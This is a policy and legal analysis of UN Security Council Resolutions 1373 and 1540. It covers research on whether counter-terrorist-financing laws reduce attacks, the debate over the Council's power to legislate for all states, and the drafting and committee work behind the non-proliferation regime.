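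Some of the gap between law and practice exists because a small country with no terrorist groups may have nobody to prosecute. Morse mentions Fiji as a state that could fairly ask why it needs strong laws on the subject at all. Evaluators are supposed to judge a country's record against the risks it faces, so a lack of trials alone should not lead to a bad rating.

Financing is also difficult to prove. The sums are often small, and the prosecutor has to show what the donor knew or intended. If the donor also helped to plan an attack or joined a banned group, charging him with that is usually easier, so convictions for financing understate how much work police do on terrorists' money. Even so, such convictions are very rare. FATF told the G20's leaders in 2015 that only about one jurisdiction in six had convicted anyone of the offence.

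In the early years, officials preferred to count frozen money. Governments had frozen or seized $100 million by the end of 2001, and Davis (2024) recalls in *Measuring the Impact of Counter-Terrorism Financing Legislation on Terrorist Activity* that people took this as a sign of success. The September 11 attacks had cost between $300,000 and $500,000, so in theory the $100 million could have funded at least 200 more attacks of that kind.

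The total amount of money frozen is a poor measure of effectiveness, because nobody knows how much of it would have gone to attacks. The total presumably included assets of people such as Yassin Kadi, whom no court convicted. A small total could mean either that banks were missing terrorists' accounts or that terrorists had stopped using banks because they expected a freeze.

### Attacks and deaths since 2001

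Terrorism increased for more than a decade after the resolution. The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile from news reports, contains fewer than 2,000 attacks for 2001 and nearly 17,000 for 2014. Only part of the increase came from better methods of collecting reports. Another database, ITERATE, shows attacks falling over roughly the same period, but it covers only transnational terrorism, such as attacks on foreigners or across a border, and leaves out most of the violence in civil wars.

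Deaths from terrorism fell 28 per cent in 2025 and attacks fell 22 per cent, both to their lowest since 2007, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026). Deaths in the West, however, rose to 57, from what appears to have been about 15 the year before. The institute's *Global Terrorism Index 2026 Briefing* (2026) counts 5,582 deaths in 2,944 attacks worldwide. Terrorism had less impact than the year before in 81 countries and more in 19. *Terrorism Incidents and Deaths Dropped in 2025*, by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports the institute's concern that the war in Iran could push the numbers up again.

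These totals are a poor measure of financing laws in any year because most of the deaths occur in a handful of wars. Pakistan, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo together accounted for nearly 70 per cent of deaths in 2025, according to *Mapped*, a summary of the index on the website Mappr. Deaths in the Middle East and North Africa have fallen by 95 per cent in ten years, according to *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* on Vision of Humanity, the institute's website. Much of that decline followed Islamic State's military defeat in Iraq and Syria.

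Terrorism totals can even fall because insurgents have won. After the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in 2021, the institute stopped counting their violence as terrorism because they had become the government.

### What researchers have found

For their systematic review *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (2006), Lum, Kennedy and Sherley found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, of which only seven contained even moderately rigorous evaluations of counterterrorism measures. Some of the measures had failed, and some appeared to have made terrorism more likely. The review came out before most countries had strong financing laws, so it can't be used to judge those laws, but it does show how little anyone knew when governments were choosing their policies.

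Davis later tried to test the effect of financing laws directly, using data on 190 countries from 1980 to 2018. She had no list of when each country passed its law, so she used the date it signed the Financing Convention and compared levels of terrorism before and after. Signing was associated with 14 per cent fewer attacks and 25 per cent fewer deaths in the Global Terrorism Database, and with 64 per cent fewer attacks and 49 per cent fewer deaths in ITERATE, which covers only transnational terrorism. A larger effect on transnational terrorism makes sense, because governments designed these laws to stop money crossing borders. She had not expected to find any effect, since most writers on the subject think the laws have done little.

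There are good reasons to doubt that the laws caused the whole difference. Davis assumes that states usually legislate within three months of signing. More than 130 states had signed by the end of 2001, but Morse found only about 20 strong laws in 2009, so for many countries the date of signing must be years too early to use as the date of the law.

The timing of the signatures is a bigger problem. States could sign the Convention only between January 2000 and December 2001, and after that could join only by accession. For most countries, comparing the years before and after signing is therefore nearly the same as comparing the years before and after the September attacks. Davis reports controls for autocracy, remittances and regulatory quality, among other things, but not for the year. Transnational terrorism was much more common in the 1980s than in the 2000s, so her estimate of the Convention's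 effect could easily include a decline that had other causes.

The 14 per cent reduction also does not apply equally to all countries, because Davis allowed the effect of signing to vary with the quality of a country's regulation, which the World Bank scores from about −2.5 to 2.5. Her estimates for the Global Terrorism Database imply 14 per cent fewer attacks in a country that scores zero, but about 6 per cent more in one that scores 1. The ITERATE estimates show the opposite pattern, with larger reductions in better-regulated countries. She suggests that pressure on financing may push terrorists towards softer targets. The data may also be insufficient to show how regulation changes the effect.

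In preliminary results that Morse describes in her article for Insight Threat Intelligence, terrorism was still increasing three years after FATF listed a country. Yet she says that attacks and deaths decline after a country adopts a comprehensive financing law, and listing pushed most countries to adopt one. If the laws reduce terrorism, listing should eventually reduce it too. Three years may be too short, since some countries took five to pass the law, or listed countries may already have been becoming more dangerous. Morse warns that the decline after adoption is only a correlation, because a government worried about terrorism may pass a law and take many other precautions at the same time.

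### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Resolution 1373 bound every state on the same night, so researchers cannot compare states it bound with states it did not. They can compare governments that acted early with those that acted late, but governments choose when to act, and fear of an attack is one reason they act sooner.

Comparing the years before and after 2001 doesn't help much either, because so much else changed in the same few months. The United States and Britain began bombing Afghanistan nine days after the vote, and Al-Qaida lost its training camps there. Airlines fitted locked cockpit doors, and police and intelligence services received far more money and new powers. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 then started a war that produced a great deal of terrorism, including attacks by the group that became Islamic State.

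Financing laws should have had the most effect on attacks that are expensive and need money from abroad. Two trends are consistent with this. No terrorist attack in the West since 2001 has come close to the scale of the September 11th attacks, and violence has shifted towards cheaper methods, such as attacks with kitchen knives, which need no donors and give banks nothing unusual to report. Davis cites a count by the US House of Representatives' homeland security committee of 75 plots against the West linked to Islamic State between 2014 and 2016, half of them by people acting alone.

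She explains this by arguing that a group with a limited budget will switch to cheaper attacks if expensive ones become harder to pay for, much as hijackers turned to other methods after airports installed metal detectors. However, better intelligence and the loss of the Afghan camps would also have made large plots harder, and Islamic State openly encouraged its supporters to attack on their own with whatever they had.

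Laws against terrorist financing probably matter least where terrorists kill the most people. A group that controls territory can tax the people who live there. Islamic State taxed money transfer businesses in Iraq and Syria, and Al-Shabaab takes a share of what Somalis abroad send home. A prosecutor in Mogadishu can charge the collectors under a sound financing law, but the law has little effect if no one can arrest them.

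## Whether the Security Council may make law for all states

In the autumn of 2001, Costa Rica's delegate told the General Assembly that the Security Council had, for the first time in history, "enacted legislation for the rest of the international community" (quoted in Talmon 2005, *The Security Council as World Legislature*). Lawyers have argued ever since about whether the UN Charter lets the Council do this, and whether fifteen governments should have that power even if it does.

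### What was new in 2001

Before Resolution 1373, the Council had often given orders to all states, but each order concerned a particular situation. In 1992, for example, the Council imposed sanctions on Libya to make it hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Every state had to apply the sanctions, but they would lose their purpose once Libya met the Council's demands. In Resolution 1373, as Szasz described it, the Council set general rules that were not tied to any named situation and had no end date.

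The criminal tribunal that the Council created in 1993 for the wars in the former Yugoslavia is a closer precedent. Every state had to cooperate with the tribunal, and to change its law if it couldn't otherwise arrest suspects and hand them over. The Council had therefore already forced parliaments to legislate, though only about crimes in one region and only for as long as the trials lasted. In the 1990s it also administered territories, drew a border and decided questions of compensation. Marschik argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator* (2005) that until 2001 all these activities dealt with a conflict in a specific place.

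Hou's *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator* proposes a test for telling legislation from other Council decisions. The decision must be binding, general (addressed to all states), and abstract (covering any case that fits a description). An order to freeze Osama bin Laden's money binds all states, but it names one person, so it isn't abstract. Clause 1(c) of resolution 1373 meets all three conditions, since it covers the assets of anyone who commits a terrorist act, including people who do so after 2001. Lawyers call a decision of this kind, with no time limit, Council legislation.

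### Happold's case against the resolution

In 2003 the international lawyer Matthew Happold concluded that the Council had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. His argument has three premises.

1. Chapter VII lets the Council respond to specific threats. Happold called its role "essentially reactive".
2. Making general law is a different activity, and it needs states' consent. The Charter works as a constitution that gives each part of the UN its own role, and it gives the Council no power to legislate.
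3. Resolution 1373 responds to terrorism in general, and it does so by making general law.

If he is right, states may have had no duty to obey, because in Article 25 they agreed to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter".

Happold's third premise, that the Council was not responding to a specific threat, is sound. The resolution's orders apply to the people behind the September 11 attacks, but they apply equally to Basque separatists and Tamil rebels, who had nothing to do with those attacks.

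The first argument is weaker. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace" and allows measures to "maintain or restore" peace, so the Council presumably doesn't have to wait for a breach before it acts. It had also described a general problem as a threat before, in January 1992, when its members' leaders declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatened international peace. Their statement imposed no obligations, so it shows that they thought a general problem could be a threat, but not what they thought the Council could order in response.

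Happold has better support in the Council's practice. Musmeci (2023), in *Taking Stock*, agrees that before resolution 1373 the Council only reacted to specific situations. But more than fifty years of not using a power is weak evidence that the Council lacks it, especially since the Cold War kept the Council from doing much for most of that time.

Article 41's open-ended list of measures also gives Happold's argument little support. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, a chapter of a textbook on the Council, addresses the missing end date by contrasting Article 41 with Article 40. Article 40 implies that provisional measures, such as ceasefires, are temporary, but nothing in the Charter implies the same of measures under Article 41. Calling a measure "legislative" does not settle anything either, because the Charter does not divide the UN's work into legislative,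 executive and judicial branches as a national constitution might.

The usual answer to the premise about consent is that states consented in advance, by joining the UN and accepting Article 25. Hou reports a more careful view from Hisashi Owada, a judge at the International Court of Justice, who said that Article 25 is in theory a collective agreement to obey, but that in substance no state has agreed beforehand to any particular matter. This seems right as a description. A government that joined in 1960 could expect orders to stop trading with an aggressor, but hardly an order to rewrite its criminal code. However, Article 25 does contain a promise to obey decisions on matters nobody can foresee, and the drafters left its limits vague.

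Some critics add that the Council took over the General Assembly's role, under Article 13, of encouraging the development of international law. But the Assembly can do so only through studies and recommendations. It never had the power to bind all states, so the Council cannot have taken that power from it.

### Talmon's limits

Talmon agrees that the Council legislated and argues that the Charter allows it to, within limits. He says the measures must have a "genuine link" to keeping the peace, be proportionate to the threat, and have the general support of the UN's members. On this view, the Council could not write a world code of contract law.

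The financing offence is easy to link to the September 11 attacks, since the hijackers needed money from abroad. Proportionality is harder to judge. The Council could have confined its orders to Al-Qaida, or set them to expire after five years unless renewed, but it did neither. In its defence, any group might have funded the next attack through any country, and the Council let states choose their own definitions and penalties. General support could come only afterwards, because few states had seen the text before the vote.

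The Charter itself limits the Council in one field, arms control. Under Article 26, the Council must draw up plans for regulating armaments and submit them to the UN's members. The drafters evidently expected governments to accept or reject such plans, so it is difficult to argue that the Council could impose a general system of arms control on them.

Another defence of resolution 1373 is that it filled a gap, because terrorists can still bank in countries that stay out of a treaty. Szasz welcomed the result for this reason. Although the Charter gives the Council no express power to make law, he thought that the ordinary ways of making it had fallen behind the world's urgent needs. Musmeci replies that practical need is not a legal reason for ignoring the rule that treaties bind only those who accept them. He is right that need alone can't create a power, but it can help show that a measure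 was proportionate if another argument has already established that the Council had the power to take it.

The gap-filling defence also justifies a temporary measure better than a permanent one. Almost every state has since joined the Financing Convention, so the gap has nearly closed, but the Council's orders are still in force. In the 2004 debate on resolution 1540, which applied the same method to weapons technology, Egypt's delegate said that rules of this kind should last only until states had concluded a treaty.

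### What the judges said in Tadić

Both sides cite the judgment that the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges gave on 2 October 1995 in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against prisoners and civilians in 1992. Tadić, the first person to stand trial before the tribunal, argued that the Council had no power to create a criminal court and that the court therefore had no power to try him. The trial judges said they could not review what the Council had done. The appeal judges disagreed, examined the question and ruled against him.

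The judges found that Article 41 gives only examples of measures, and that its one firm requirement is that the measures do not involve armed force. The Charter does not mention criminal courts, but the Council could create one to restore peace. The judges said the Council has "a broad discretion" in choosing measures because the choice involves political judgments about complex situations. They also held that the Council is not "unbound by law" and must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles.

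If the Council can set up a criminal court under Article 41, it is hard to see why it could not also use that article to order states to pass a criminal law. This is the best support Talmon's side can draw from the case. But the court dealt with one war, so the judges did not have to decide whether the Council may respond to a threat not tied to a particular place.

The judges in Tadić's case also made a remark that Happold's side can use. Tsagourias (2011), in *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter*, quotes their statement that no UN body is "formally empowered to enact directly binding law on international legal subjects". They were answering Tadić's argument that only a legislature can establish a court "by law". They replied that the UN has no legislature, but that the tribunal was valid because the Council had acted under its Charter powers. Out of that context,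 the remark sounds like a ruling against Council legislation six years before Resolution 1373.

In 1997, a trial chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda was more deferential in *Kanyabashi*, holding that judges may not decide whether a threat to the peace exists. If that is correct, no court could accept Happold's first premise, even if it agreed with him.

### Does silence count as agreement?

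Under the law of treaties, the way the parties apply a treaty can settle what an unclear passage means. The Charter has already changed in this way. Despite the wording of Article 27, states now accept that a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, and the International Court of Justice relied on that practice in 1971. States could have accepted Council legislation in the same way.

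Few governments complained after resolution 1373. Jeremy Greenstock, the first chair of the Counter-Terrorism Committee, told the Council that states had come to his meetings "not with complaints about the Security Council—which they might well have had". Musmeci argues that governments kept quiet because nobody had consulted the wider membership and few wanted to oppose a counterterrorism measure in the weeks after the attacks. Their silence is therefore poor evidence of what they thought about the Charter.

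Events in July 2002 suggest that states' silence about resolution 1373 was meaningful, because many of them objected to another general resolution that they disliked. The United States wanted to protect peacekeepers from the new International Criminal Court, and in resolution 1422 the Council asked the court to refrain for a year from prosecuting peacekeepers from countries that had not joined it. Lawyers disagree about whether this was legislation, and Talmon thinks it wasn't. Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa protested in a joint letter, and delegates complained that the Council was altering a treaty and was not responding to a particular set of facts. Canada had by then passed an act to carry out resolution 1373.

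The evidence that states accept this kind of lawmaking is stronger from 2014. More than 100 states sponsored resolution 2178, on foreign fighters. Another 2017 order, on returning fighters, had 66 sponsors, and a 2019 order on financing had 69. Musmeci read the speeches that delegates gave in the Council and found almost no one questioning its right to make such rules. Delegates complained about other things, as when Egypt objected in 2017 to "new and costly obligations". He concludes that states have accepted a reading of Article 41 that permits general rules, but only against terrorism. He reaches this conclusion even though he agrees with the critics that the Charter as written confines the Council to specific situations.

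His evidence has some weaknesses. Little more than a third of the UN's members sponsored the two later resolutions, and he looked only at statements made inside the Council, where a government that opposes a popular counterterrorism text may prefer not to speak. He also suggests that governments welcome these resolutions partly because they can use them against their own opponents, and that some governments protest by not carrying them out. Even so, a state that now denied the Council's power to adopt resolution 1373 would have to explain why it had reported on its own compliance for 25 years.

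States' acceptance of Council legislation on terrorism would not automatically extend to other subjects, including AI. In 2004 several governments denied that the Council could legislate on weapons technology, and others accepted such legislation only as an exception.

Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, is more sceptical. He argues that the Council never acquired a general power to legislate, and that it has largely avoided doing so over the past decade because of resistance to resolution 1540. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the orders of 2017 and 2019, unless one treats them as details added to existing rules. Wang nevertheless thinks the resolutions are binding and not *ultra vires*. He calls them cases of *détournement de pouvoir*, a French legal term for using a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. The label is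 odd for resolutions he considers binding, since a French court would normally annul such an act.

### Fifteen governments and everyone else

Even if the Council had the legal power to adopt Resolution 1373, using it may have been unfair to those bound by the resolution. According to Musmeci, the United States consulted only the other permanent members before circulating its draft. The Charter says the Council acts on behalf of all members, but most of those without a seat learned of the resolution from the news.

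A state can refuse to sign a treaty, as Marschik points out, and it negotiates the treaty's rules as the legal equal of every other state. Council legislation removes both protections. José Alvarez, an American international lawyer, wrote in 2003 that such legislation "circumvents the vehicle par excellence of community interest", meaning the multilateral treaty. He worried more that a dominant power could use the Council to turn its own preferences into law for every state. Resolution 1373, which the United States drafted, is a fair example.

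The permanent members can also veto any rule that would burden them. In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft that called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit, after American officials had said Russia was developing such a weapon. The five did bind themselves on terrorism, and all of them had to bring their own laws into line, but unlike other states, each could have vetoed any obligation it was unwilling to accept.

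The veto also protects a rule from repeal once the Council has adopted it. A national parliament can repeal a bad law by the same vote that passed it, but repealing resolution 1373 would require nine Council votes and no veto. A single permanent member could therefore keep it in force indefinitely, even if the other 192 UN members wanted it repealed.

Parliaments have their own objection to resolution 1373. When a government signs a treaty, its legislators can usually refuse to ratify it or insist on reservations. Under the resolution, they could debate how to write the financing offence but could not lawfully decide against having one. Pakistan's delegate raised this objection in 2004, when he spoke of obligations that "Governments and sovereign legislatures have not freely accepted". Britain's ministers avoided even a debate in Parliament when they froze assets by order.

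Defenders of the Council usually argue first that it needed to act quickly. The Financing Convention had shown how slowly treaties can come into force. That was a good reason for speed, but it does not explain why the Council heard no other states in the weeks before or after the vote, or why its orders never expire.

Defenders of the resolution also point out that the vote was unanimous. A resolution needs nine votes, so the five permanent members need the support of at least four of the ten elected members, and any seven elected members can block a text by withholding their votes. In 2001 the elected members included Bangladesh, Jamaica, Mali and Singapore, which had little in common except that none was a great power. Their agreement gives the resolution some legitimacy, but it is uncertain how freely they gave it, because they voted without speaking while the ruins in New York were still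 burning a few miles from the chamber.

A stronger reply is that states kept considerable control over how they carried out the orders, since each wrote its own statute. That freedom has shrunk. Musmeci observes that later resolutions, especially the 2019 resolution on financing, spell out in detail what national law must contain. He would like the Council either to return to broader orders or to pay for the help poorer states need to follow detailed ones.

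Consultation has improved since 2001. Sponsors now negotiate informally with many governments before a vote, and the Council invites non-members and outside experts to speak at its meetings. But those speeches generally come after the Council has adopted the text, so the informal talks matter more. Nobody publishes a record of these talks, which makes it impossible to say how often a country outside the Council has had a clause removed.

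### Subsidiarity

Tsagourias argues that law alone cannot stop the UN's powers from growing at the expense of its members', because the Charter contains no enforceable criteria and requires no court to hear such disputes. He suggests relying instead on subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should act only where a lower one cannot achieve the aim as well. The principle comes from Catholic social teaching, and the European Union has written it into its treaties. He finds it in Article 2(7) of the Charter, which protects states' domestic affairs.

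The principle supports some parts of resolution 1373 better than others. Money moves to wherever the law is weakest, so one country's strict law on terrorist financing achieves little if its neighbour has none. Treaties had not closed this gap, which justifies a common rule from the Council. The same reasoning does not extend to prison terms for financiers, which governments can set for themselves, and in 2001 the Council left that to them. The order to have "effective border controls" is a harder case. Weak borders in one state can endanger another, but what works depends so much on local conditions that a general order adds little.

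The argument is a strained interpretation of Article 2(7), because the article makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. It works better as advice to diplomats, who could ask whether states need the Council to impose each clause in a draft, though the Council would still be judging whether its own action was needed.

### Why no court has settled the question

Nobody can sue the Security Council at the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties to cases there. The question of whether the Council may make law for all states could still reach the court in two ways. A state sued by another for carrying out or ignoring a resolution could raise the resolution's validity in its defence. The General Assembly could also request an advisory opinion, and no permanent member could veto the request. The Assembly has not requested one on resolution 1373 in the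 quarter of a century since the Council adopted it.

The International Court of Justice has been cautious when related questions have come before it. In 1962 it said that each UN body must, at least initially, determine its own jurisdiction. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia it denied having a general power to review the Council's decisions, but it still considered the objections to one of them.

The Lockerbie case came closest to a test. In March 1992 Libya sued Britain and the United States at the International Court of Justice, arguing that a 1971 treaty on aviation security allowed it to try the two suspects itself. Three days after the hearings on interim measures ended, the Council ordered Libya to hand the men over. In April the court refused Libya's request for interim measures because, on the face of it, the duty to obey the Council prevailed over the treaty. The court left the validity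 of the resolution for later but never ruled on it, because the parties settled and ended the case in 2003.

Other courts have had even less reason to decide whether the Council may make law for all states. The EU judges in *Kadi* reviewed the EU's own regulation, not the Council's resolution. The Yugoslavia tribunal could examine the Council's powers because the Council had used them to create it, but people accused of financing terrorism are tried in national courts, which the Council did not create.

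Musmeci argues that states may still refuse, as a last resort, to comply with a resolution they believe breaches the Charter, though this makes every government the judge of its own obligations. He cites the Organization of African Unity, whose members announced in June 1998 that they would stop applying the sanctions on Libya unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a neutral country. The two governments agreed that August, before the African deadline, to a trial in the Netherlands. No group of states has organised a similar refusal over resolution 1373.

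## Resolution 1540: the same method applied to weapons technology

In resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, the Security Council again gave every state orders about its national law with no end date, this time concerning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in private hands. The resemblance to resolution 1373, adopted two and a half years earlier, was deliberate. Early in 2003, Britain had sent other EU governments a paper that drew lessons from the Counter-Terrorism Committee and suggested a "Counter-Proliferation Committee", as Datan (2005) recounts in *Security Council Resolution 1540*.

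### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to a uranium enrichment company. Enrichment uses centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Khan took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, where he ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for the country's bomb. From the late 1980s, he and a group of middlemen also sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

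Khan's network spread the work across several countries. For Libya's order, a middleman in Dubai arranged for a factory in Malaysia to make centrifuge parts. The factory's owners said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 American and German officials had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, and found the parts on board. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

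The weapons treaties were of limited use against such a business. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regulates governments and doesn't require them to criminalise private dealing in nuclear weapons. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons do require their members to ban those weapons at home, but many members had not passed the laws, and states outside the treaties had no such duty. No treaty covered missiles. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a guide from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes the resolution as an attempt to close this gap in the treaties' coverage of "non-state actors", meaning people and organisations that do not act for a government.

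### What states have to do

The first of three binding paragraphs in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* forbids states from giving any support to non-state actors that try to make, obtain, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. The second requires states to pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of this, or from helping or financing it.

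The third paragraph is about ordinary goods and materials as well as weapons. States must:

- keep account of sensitive items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport;
- protect them physically;
- police their borders against trafficking and illegal brokering;
- control exports, including goods that only pass through the country, and check who will finally use them.

These controls must prevent proliferation in general, so they apply to a sale to the Libyan government as well as a sale to Al-Qaida.

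The resolution defines a non-state actor as anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. Khan ran a government laboratory, but Pakistan said he made his sales without permission. If so, he fits the definition. Many people doubted Pakistan's claim, and Datan points out that the definition lets the Council avoid the question of a state's own responsibility for proliferation.

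Most of these duties call for "appropriate effective" laws or measures, and the Council defined neither word. "Appropriate" leaves room for differences between countries, since Luxembourg needs less elaborate rules for nuclear material than South Korea. "Effective" presumably rules out a statute that nobody enforces. But each government judges whether its own laws meet the description, and the resolution gives the committee no authority to declare them inadequate. The resolution also sets no minimum penalty and lets states punish breaches of export rules with civil fines alone.

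Paragraph 5 limits the effect of these orders. A Council order normally prevails over a treaty, but the Council decided that nothing in this resolution should conflict with or change the rights and duties of parties to the three main weapons treaties. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, and resolution 1540 does not reduce that right. The International Atomic Energy Agency and its counterpart for chemical weapons remain responsible for inspections. The clause also does not affect the nuclear arsenals that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the five permanent members to keep for the time being.

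### Six months of drafts

President George W. Bush asked the General Assembly in September 2003 for a resolution that would make proliferation a crime everywhere. The permanent members began exchanging drafts in October and formally kept the talks to themselves until March 2004. But according to Datan, early drafts circulated among other governments, journalists and campaign groups, and new versions sometimes appeared every three or four days.

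The five permanent members argued partly about the use of force. The December drafts called on states to cooperate to prevent "and if necessary interdict" suspicious shipments. Eleven countries had recently agreed on principles for the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led arrangement for stopping such cargoes at sea, in the air and on land, and the word "interdict" could have been read as the Council's approval of it. The Council's authority was already a sensitive subject because the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq in March 2003, citing a resolution that other members read differently. A draft of 24 March 2004 replaced "interdict" with "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". China was the last of the five to agree, and did so only after the word was removed.

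Other states won further changes once the draft was formally before them. In one paragraph, "counter the threat" became "address the threat", although the next paragraph of the final text still begins "Further to counter that threat". States without nuclear weapons complained that the early drafts did not mention disarmament. The sponsors added one reference to it before 15 April and another later that month. Datan suspects that they had left disarmament out so that they could offer it as a concession.

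About fifty delegations spoke at the Council's open debate on 22 April. India said it would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its Parliament. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, objected to the use of Chapter VII and said it would allow no inspections of its nuclear sites. Both had practical as well as constitutional reasons to be wary, since they had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Council was legislating less than three months after Khan's confession. The final text calls on states to promote only those treaties "to which they are parties", so it does not call on India or Pakistan to promote the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

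Britain's ambassador assured members during the debate that the resolution would not authorise enforcement action against anyone. The text supports him, because in paragraph 11 the Council says it will take "further decisions" if needed. Six days later all fifteen members, including Pakistan, voted in favour. The official record of the UN Security Council (2004) shows the president inviting members to explain their votes, as nobody had done in 2001.

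| | Resolution 1373 | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from draft to vote | About two days | About six months |
| Open debate on the draft | None | Six days before the vote |
| Definitions | None | Non-state actors, means of delivery and related materials |
| Existing treaties | No protection | Paragraph 5 leaves them intact |
| Committee's first mandate | No end date | Two years |

Consultation made the resolution easier for governments to accept but seems to have changed its orders little. By 19 December 2003, when only the permanent members were formally negotiating, the paragraph on domestic controls already opened with nearly its final wording. By January the reference to Chapter VII covered every operative paragraph, and it stayed that way despite Pakistan's objection. Most of the later changes Datan traces are in the preamble or in requests. Outsiders may have had more influence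 than this suggests, since many saw the drafts unofficially.

### The committee and its matrix

The 1540 Committee, like the Counter-Terrorism Committee, consists of all fifteen Council members. Its mandate was originally for two years, but the Council has kept extending it. In November 2022 the Council extended it to 30 November 2032, according to the committee chair's remarks to members in a United Nations press release.

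A Group of Experts with up to nine members does most of the committee's detailed work. For each state, the experts fill in a table called the matrix, which divides the resolution's duties into many separate measures. In one row they might record whether the country licenses exports, with columns for nuclear, chemical and biological items and a space for the relevant statute. The experts take their information from the state's reports and public sources, and the government can correct it. The committee says the matrix is not a test of compliance. Officials can use it to find missing laws, but like the early written reports on resolution 1373, it shows much less about how existing laws work in practice.

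By March 2026, 185 states had sent a first report and 157 had named an official as a point of contact, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Eight UN members had therefore not reported after almost 22 years, whereas every member had reported on resolution 1373 within two years. The committee finished its latest comprehensive review in 2022. In a summary published by the United Nations, its chair credited states with "significant progress" but called full implementation "a long-term task". The next review is due by December 2027.

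### Who controls the experts

The committee works by consensus, and in recent years its members have argued more about the Group of Experts than about the resolution. In February 2024 they agreed on five new experts, according to the United Nations' *1540 Committee Chair Briefs Security Council on Government Efforts in Past Year*. By August 2025 the group had vacancies again and the committee had not adopted its programme of work. The United Nations' *Security Council Split Over Export Controls, Peaceful Use of Nuclear Technology* (2025) reports that delegates called for an end to the deadlock. In March 2026 the group had six of its nine experts.

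The United States wants the experts to have more freedom, while Russia wants them to act under the committee's strict direction. Any member can block the experts' proposals. In November 2025 the American delegate complained that one Council member had prevented the experts from attending regional meetings, and Russia objected at the same session to what it saw as attempts to widen their mandate. Russia has a reasonable point that governments agreed to a committee of states, not an independent inspectorate. But experts who can't attend regional meetings lose an easy way to learn what customs and licensing officials need.

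In 2026 the committee also lacked a chair, because of a dispute about Iran. The Council allocates its committee chairs together, and France, Britain and the United States insisted on including the committee for the Iran sanctions, which they hold came back into force in 2025. Members who reject that view would not accept an allocation that included it, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). Some of the 1540 Committee's work continued without a chair. Britain, as president of the Council in February, submitted the committee's programme of work, and the United States gave the committee's annual briefing in March.

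### Passing a law and controlling exports

Governments that had objected to resolution 1540 soon passed laws of the kind it required. Pakistan adopted an export control act in September 2004, and India adopted a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005. India now also trains officials from other countries. In February 2026 it held its second annual course on the resolution at a customs academy, for more than 20 officials from nine countries, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Still, India's 2005 law did not properly cover the financing of proliferation, which the Council had ordered states to prohibit. Parliament added this prohibition in 2022, citing FATF's standards as well as the UN's.

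Malaysia took longer, passing a general law on exports of sensitive goods only in April 2010, six years after the resolution and a few days before its prime minister attended a nuclear security summit in Washington. By then, American pressure probably mattered at least as much as the Council's order. UNODA reports that only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states to which Malaysia belongs, have export control legislation today.

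A ban on making a nerve agent needs a statute, police and a court, which nearly every country already has. Export control also needs specialists, because most of the goods concerned are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. A pump that a dairy could use may also be suitable for an enrichment plant. Officials have to know which specifications matter, check whether the buyer exists, and refuse profitable sales on suspicion. More than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and other institutions took part in Costa Rica's April 2026 workshop on its plan for carrying out the resolution.

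The Council ordered states to control exports but did not order them to adopt lists of controlled goods, which make such controls usable. Paragraph 6 only "calls upon" states to develop these lists "when necessary". The definition of "related materials" refers to items covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", which apparently include informal groups of supplier countries whose lists most states did not help write. States do not have to follow the committee's first technical guide to export controls, which it approved around September 2025, more than two decades after the order, according to a chair's statement published by the United Nations.

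Some governments also see tighter controls as a threat to their development. In the resolution's preamble, the Council tried to satisfy both sides by stating that non-proliferation should not hamper peaceful trade and that peaceful aims should not serve as a cover for weapons. Delegates were still divided over this in August 2025. A developing country that must import advanced equipment has less to gain from strict licensing than the country that exports the equipment, particularly if it makes no controlled goods itself.

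No international body presses states on export licensing the way FATF presses them on terrorist financing. FATF's standards on weapons proliferation cover money and assets, and its assessors do not rate how well a country's customs officers inspect machine parts. Companies do much of the screening. The courier group DHL told UN staff in March 2026 that it checks shipments, customers and suppliers against UN, American and European sanctions lists. These checks catch buyers who are already listed, but a newly formed trading company in Dubai would pass.

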